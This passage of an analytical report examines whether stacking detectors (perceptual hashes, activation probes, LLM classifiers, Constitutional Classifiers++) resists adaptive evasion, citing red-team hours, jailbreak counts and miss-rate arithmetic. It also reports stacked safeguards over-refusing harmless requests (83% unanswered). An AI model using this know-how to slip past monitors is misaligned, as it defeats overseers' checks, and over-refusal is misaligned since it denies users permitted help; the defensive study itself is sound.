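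A simplified example with two strengths, 10 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0 shows why this helps. An attacker can flip the second bit by lowering its strength by just over 0.1. If the hash instead uses the sum and the difference of the two strengths, each divided by √2, the new strengths are about 7.1 and 7.0, and flipping either bit takes a change of at least 7. The weakest bit is now much harder to flip, but the first bit is easier to flip than before, because the total of the squared strengths is still 100.01.

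Jiang and colleagues tested RD-PHash on 400 pictures, half real photographs and half AI-generated. They report that it reduced the number of bits attackers could flip by up to 71%, compared with the original hashes and with CertPHash, which was trained to be provably resistant to small changes. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, RD-PHash was about as robust to changes in brightness and compression as the original hashes, and better at recognising cropped or rotated copies.

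It also kept the bits informative. On a scale where 1 means a bit is 0 and 1 equally often, the RD-PHash version of PDQ scored 1.00 and two CertPHash versions scored 0.50 and 0.43. A bit that scores 0.50 takes the same value about 89% of the time, so it is much less useful for telling pictures apart.

The evidence that RD-PHash is more robust than CertPHash is limited. The detailed results compare the two only under a black-box attack. The white-box results compare RD-PHash with the original pHash and PDQ instead. The researchers tested evasion but not forgery, and RD-PHash has no proof of resistance. Strong white-box attacks still flipped many of its bits, and the researchers leave a wider range of adaptive attacks to future work.

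The random weights don't have to stay secret for the method to help. In the white-box tests, the attacker knew all of them, and RD-PHash still did better than the original hashes. In slides about the work, Jiang and colleagues suggest that optimised weights could replace the random ones. That would make sense only if the benefit comes from spreading out the strengths rather than from surprising the attacker.

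Public weights are also more practical, because platforms can share a list only if they all compute codes the same way. If a platform used its own secret weights, someone with access to the original images would have to compute a separate list for it.

### A limit on secret random weights

A theorem from data processing shows why a detector can't rely on secret random weights indefinitely. It concerns linear sketches, which compress a long list of numbers into a shorter list of weighted sums. Programs use them, often with random weights, to estimate properties of data too large to store. NeuralHash computes 96 weighted sums of a picture's features, which form a linear sketch, and then reduces each sum to a bit.

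*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) studies linear sketches that estimate an input's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. It proves that an attacker who chooses each input based on earlier answers can make even rough estimates unreliable, unless the sketch contains almost as many numbers as the input.

The attacker doesn't need to see the weights, and the number of queries required is polynomial in the size of the sketch. The theorem holds even if the defender has unlimited computing power, and it extends to sketches that add fresh randomness to their answers. A 2026 survey, *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, still presents the theorem as a limit on linear sketches.

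Keeping the fixed weights of a random projection secret therefore does not by itself guarantee lasting protection against someone who can keep making queries. The theorem does not prove that any particular hash or probe will fail. It concerns estimating length, which is a different task from matching pictures. It also assumes that the attacker can submit any list of numbers, whereas someone using a hashing service can change only pixels and a chatbot user can change only words. A polynomial number of queries may also be far more than a live service would allow.

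The number of queries a sketch can withstand depends on how it calculates its answers. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) studies a popular sketch that finds the largest entries in a list. An attack on the usual method needs about as many queries as the sketch has numbers, while the paper's improved method can withstand roughly the square of that. For a sketch of 1,000 numbers, that means about 1,000 queries versus about 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

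A defender could therefore limit queries or replace the weights before an attacker learns too much. But replacing a perceptual hash's weights would also require recomputing its list of hashes.

### Noise in activation probes

Activations vary slightly even when nobody adds randomness. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Servers also store numbers in different formats, some of which round more coarsely than others.

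In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often this noise changes a probe's verdict. Khatri trained 768 probes on three open models to recognise either positive film reviews or spam messages, then varied the batch size and number format. When the probes were applied to the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300.

When the probes read the 20th token of the model's reply, 2.8% of verdicts changed, almost all because the text itself was different. Rounding had sometimes led the model to choose a different token, which changed the rest of the reply. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different text, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched.

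A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed most of this. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other.

Rounding noise therefore changes at most a tiny share of verdicts on a fixed text. Khatri did not test it as a defence, and expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these because they have to work at low false positive rates on harder inputs.

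No published work appears to test deliberate randomness as a defence for activation probes. The closest evidence comes from the image classifiers with noise added to their internal numbers. Some of the protection survived averaging, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. Pictures are easier to change gradually than text, so these results may not carry over to probes.

Noise large enough to change a probe's verdicts would also give persistent users more chances to evade it. Without added noise, a probe almost always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so a user whose request is flagged has to reword it. With noise, resending the identical request might be enough. The operator could prevent this by reusing the first verdict for identical text, but a user could get around that by changing a few words.

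## Do several detectors do better than one?

A second detector helps only by catching what the first one misses. Detectors that work in similar ways tend to miss the same inputs, and an attacker can look for inputs that get past all of them. Anthropic has tested a system that combines a probe with a text classifier, and red-teamers (people paid or invited to attack it) found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours. Apple planned to combine two hashes with human review, but abandoned the plan before anyone could test it in use.

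### What two miss rates leave open

On Google DeepMind's rewritten cyberattack requests, the selected probe missed 42.46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. If a company ran both and raised an alarm when either one flagged a request, an attack would get through only if both missed it.

If the two detectors fail independently, both miss 0.4246 × 0.2065 = 8.8% of the attacks. If the probe misses everything that Flash misses, both miss 20.65%, and the probe adds nothing. Of the 431 prompts in the test, 38 would get through in the first case and 89 in the second. We can't tell from the separate miss rates which case is closer to the truth.

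Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if the detectors fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same inputs. For the probe and Flash, the formula gives 8.8% plus 20.0% times ρ. If the correlation were 0.3, 14.8% of the attacks would get through. The worst case is 20.65%, at a correlation of about 0.59.

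The company could instead raise an alarm only when both detectors flag an input. The table shows the results of both rules on the rewritten attacks and the harmless security questions. Alone, the probe flagged 6.71% of the harmless questions and Flash flagged 14.09%.

| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, fully overlapping errors | Harmless questions flagged, independent errors | Harmless questions flagged, fully overlapping errors |
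|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can raise the alarm | 8.8% | 20.7% | 19.9% | 14.1% |
| Both must agree | 54.3% | 42.5% | 0.9% | 6.7% |

Letting either detector raise the alarm reduces misses and adds false alarms, while requiring both to agree does the opposite. These effects are larger when the detectors' errors are independent.

These percentages are for a fixed set of prompts. An attacker doesn't have to pick prompts at random and can keep searching until one gets past both detectors, so even a very low joint miss rate doesn't guarantee protection.

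### Which detectors fail together?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often detectors make the same mistakes when they check an AI agent's next action, such as deleting a database. Of the 560 test actions that the detectors should have blocked, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time.

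A set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text missed 13.4% on its own. Paired with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules were less accurate than a second judge, but adding them to the first helped much more, probably because they work so differently from the judges.

A detector's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how much it added to a group. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by about a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself. But when Yang counted referring an action to a human as a miss, the list caught two or three actions that each group of three judges had missed.

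Some overlap arises because certain inputs are hard for any detector. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap this explained; estimates ranged from 32% to 62%. Also, nobody was trying to evade the detectors. Even so, the rules missed 52.9% on actions from an unfamiliar field, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

Anthropic has also added a detector that uses the monitored model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. This figure measures agreement between the two detectors, so it doesn't show that they catch different things. Since June 2026, however, self-assessment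 has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence that it catches things they miss.

### Apple's second hash

Once an account reached 30 matches, Apple planned to run its second hash on its own servers to reject forged matches before staff saw the pictures. Both hashes had to match, so a forger would have to fool both, but an evader only one.

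A forger could study NeuralHash on a phone but could not inspect the second hash, which stayed on Apple's servers. The second hash would check only pictures that matched NeuralHash, so it would never see an illegal picture altered to avoid that match. Requiring both hashes to match would also miss more ordinary copies. If each hash independently recognised 95% of them, the two together would confirm only about 90%.

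Human review has the same limitation, because reviewers can correct false matches but can't recover pictures that the hashes missed. Apple did not have the original illegal images, so its reviewers were to decide only whether a picture was CSAM, not whether it was the one on the list. This would also have guarded against a government adding political pictures to the list, as long as the reviewers followed Apple's instructions.

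Apple never tested this arrangement in use. Its published test on 100 million photographs measured NeuralHash's false matches, so it doesn't show how often the second hash would have rejected a forgery.

A platform that wanted to catch more evasion would instead accept a match under either hash. How much this helped would depend on the edit. If changing 30% of the bits defeats a match, about 96% of the rotated pictures in the tests by Madden and colleagues would get past both PDQ and NeuralHash. For pictures with darkened edges, the share would be between 1% and 44%.

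### Six hashes attacked separately

A 2026 master's thesis in digital forensics compared six hashing configurations on the same 500 photographs. The configurations were PDQ, NeuralHash, pHash at two hash lengths, and two versions of a design called SmartHash, one that hashes the whole picture and one that hashes overlapping blocks.

Hashing a picture in blocks lets each part contribute separately to the result, which might offer some of the benefits of several detectors. The attacks still evaded all six configurations with every picture, at thresholds suitable for practical use. The altered pictures remained structurally very similar to the originals. The attacker could calculate gradients from the hash or a stand-in for it.

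Forgery results varied more. Against the 64-bit pHash, the attack produced an exact match for 42.2% of pictures, but 99.4% matched when the codes were allowed to differ by up to a tenth. NeuralHash was also highly vulnerable to these near-collisions. PDQ, the longer pHash and both versions of SmartHash were more resistant, at least to the methods in the thesis.

The thesis attributes SmartHash's resistance to its use of cut-offs that depend on the picture when it turns features into a code. The picture being altered therefore has different cut-offs from the one it is meant to match. More generally, the thesis found that a hash's design mattered more than the length of its code.

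Each attack targeted one hash at a time, so the results don't show whether one altered picture could evade all six, or whether a forged match under one hash would also match under another. A combination of hashes could be harder to defeat than any one of them, but the separate success rates aren't enough to work out how much harder.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Running two detectors on every request would lose much of a probe's cost advantage. Kramár and colleagues therefore used a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe clears low-scoring requests, flags high-scoring ones and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

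With about 8% of cases going to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe alone (2.64% weighted error) or Flash alone (2.04%). The researchers report that a cascade could beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. But sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if the 8% were of average length. The reported cost may be lower because the thresholds were different or because the requests passed on were shorter than average.

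A cascade can beat Flash because the probe is right about some cases that Flash gets wrong. For example, Flash flagged about twice as many harmless security questions as the probe did. Beyond a certain point, passing more cases to Flash made the overall error rise again.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error ranges overlapped for most settings. The researchers also chose the best settings from their test results, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it would on new data. They considered this a minor problem because they varied only one quantity. Flash also worked better in the cascade than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level they compared.

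The main weakness of a cascade is that the language model never receives the attacks that the probe confidently scores as safe. Suppose the probe scores 30 of 100 disguised attacks below the lower threshold, flags 30 and passes 40 to the language model. If the language model misses 20% of those 40, or 8, then 38 attacks get through. Even if it caught all 40, the 30 that scored below the threshold would still get through.

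The operator could lower the first threshold, but more harmless requests would then go to the language model. The cascade's overall error combines nine kinds of test, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean it missed fewer rewritten attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's cascade differs from Google DeepMind's in how it uses the second detector. When the linear probe flags an exchange, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the request and the reply together, and the system combines the two scores:

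final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe's score is 4 and the classifier's is −2, the final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. With a threshold of 0, the system would stop the reply even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. With a threshold of 2, it would let the reply continue. (These scores and thresholds are invented.)

Cunningham and colleagues tested several combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe and the text classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than a pair of text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. All of them were trained on similar data, so the difference is probably because the probe uses activations and the classifiers use text. The researchers chose the best weights for combining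 the scores using the same test data, but equal weights worked almost as well.

They then invited people to attack the complete system while it protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as high-risk if it worked for more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table compares the result with those for three other systems.

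| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

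Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and the one high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a strategy that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions.

With so few discoveries, luck could explain much of the difference between the systems. If Constitutional Classifiers++ had the same underlying rate of weaknesses as the cascade of two text classifiers, the chance of finding no more than one weakness in 198,000 attempts would still be about 48%. If it were only as strong as the previous generation, the chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although people learn from earlier ones.

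More testing can also reveal weaknesses that earlier testing missed. Anthropic reports that an earlier bug bounty for the previous generation found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many questions. The later tests in the table found four that got answers to all the target questions. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

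The 0.05% refusal rate includes any attacks in the traffic, so the share of requests refused by mistake could be lower. The improvement over the previous generation also depends on which version of it is the baseline. The originally published system refused 0.38% of traffic, but the version in this comparison refused only 0.073%. The cascade without a probe refused slightly less traffic than the one with it, so the clearest gain from adding the probe was that the system needed less computation.

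Anthropic's later safeguards intervened more often. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. This figure isn't comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and these safeguards covered more subjects. Two months later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

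Companies also add detectors after an attack succeeds. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a technique designed to evade it.

A detector also works only when it is switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Tests of a complete system don't measure how well it handles traffic that bypasses part of it.

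### Combinations under adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests and automated attacks that adapted to each safeguard. The safeguards included two linear probes and a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful text. Without any safeguard, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time.

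The guard model cut this to 3%. The better of the two probes blocked 89% of the harmful requests in plain form, but none of the adapted ones. When the researchers attacked four pairs of safeguards directly, no pair did better than its stronger member. The two probes together let through 75% of attacks and the better probe alone let through 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

All seven safeguards together also showed no clear benefit over the guard model alone, letting through 2% compared with its 3%. Without the guard model, the remaining six let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The researchers would have predicted 47% from testing each safeguard separately, so the improvement was smaller than expected.

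One reason the prediction failed is that the separate tests used different prompts. For a given request, one prompt might evade the first safeguard and another the second, without either evading both. Separate tests can therefore overstate how often the safeguards fail together. They can also understate it, because an attacker facing the whole system can search for a prompt that evades every safeguard, and one safeguard can change what another receives.

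The seven safeguards together also left 83% of a set of harmless requests that were deliberately similar to harmful ones unanswered, compared with 8% for the model alone. Adding up the refusals from each safeguard on its own predicted only 60%. Some safeguards change how the model responds, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

The results might differ for current systems. On a more cautious model, Llama 2, the better probe blocked 49% of the adapted prompts instead of none. Each probe also read only one layer, while Anthropic's probe reads every layer. The guard model's success also depended on the attack. A second method got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

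| Combination | Attack tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's two hashes and human review | None in use | Unknown |
| Six hashing configurations, tested separately | Gradient attacks on one hash at a time | Every picture evaded each hash |
| Probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade | Prompts written in advance, without adapting to the cascade | Lower overall error than either detector |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 1,736 hours of attempts by people | One high-risk weakness |
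| Seven safeguards tested by Alotaibi and Ahmed | Automated attacks on the whole system | 2% success with the guard model, 57% without it |

The attackers' access differed, as did the defences. Attackers in the hash comparison could calculate gradients and had to defeat only one hash. Anthropic's red-teamers had to find prompts that got past two detectors and the model's refusal training. Their low success rate therefore can't be attributed to the combination of detectors alone, and it doesn't show how well the system would resist someone who had obtained the probe and the classifier.
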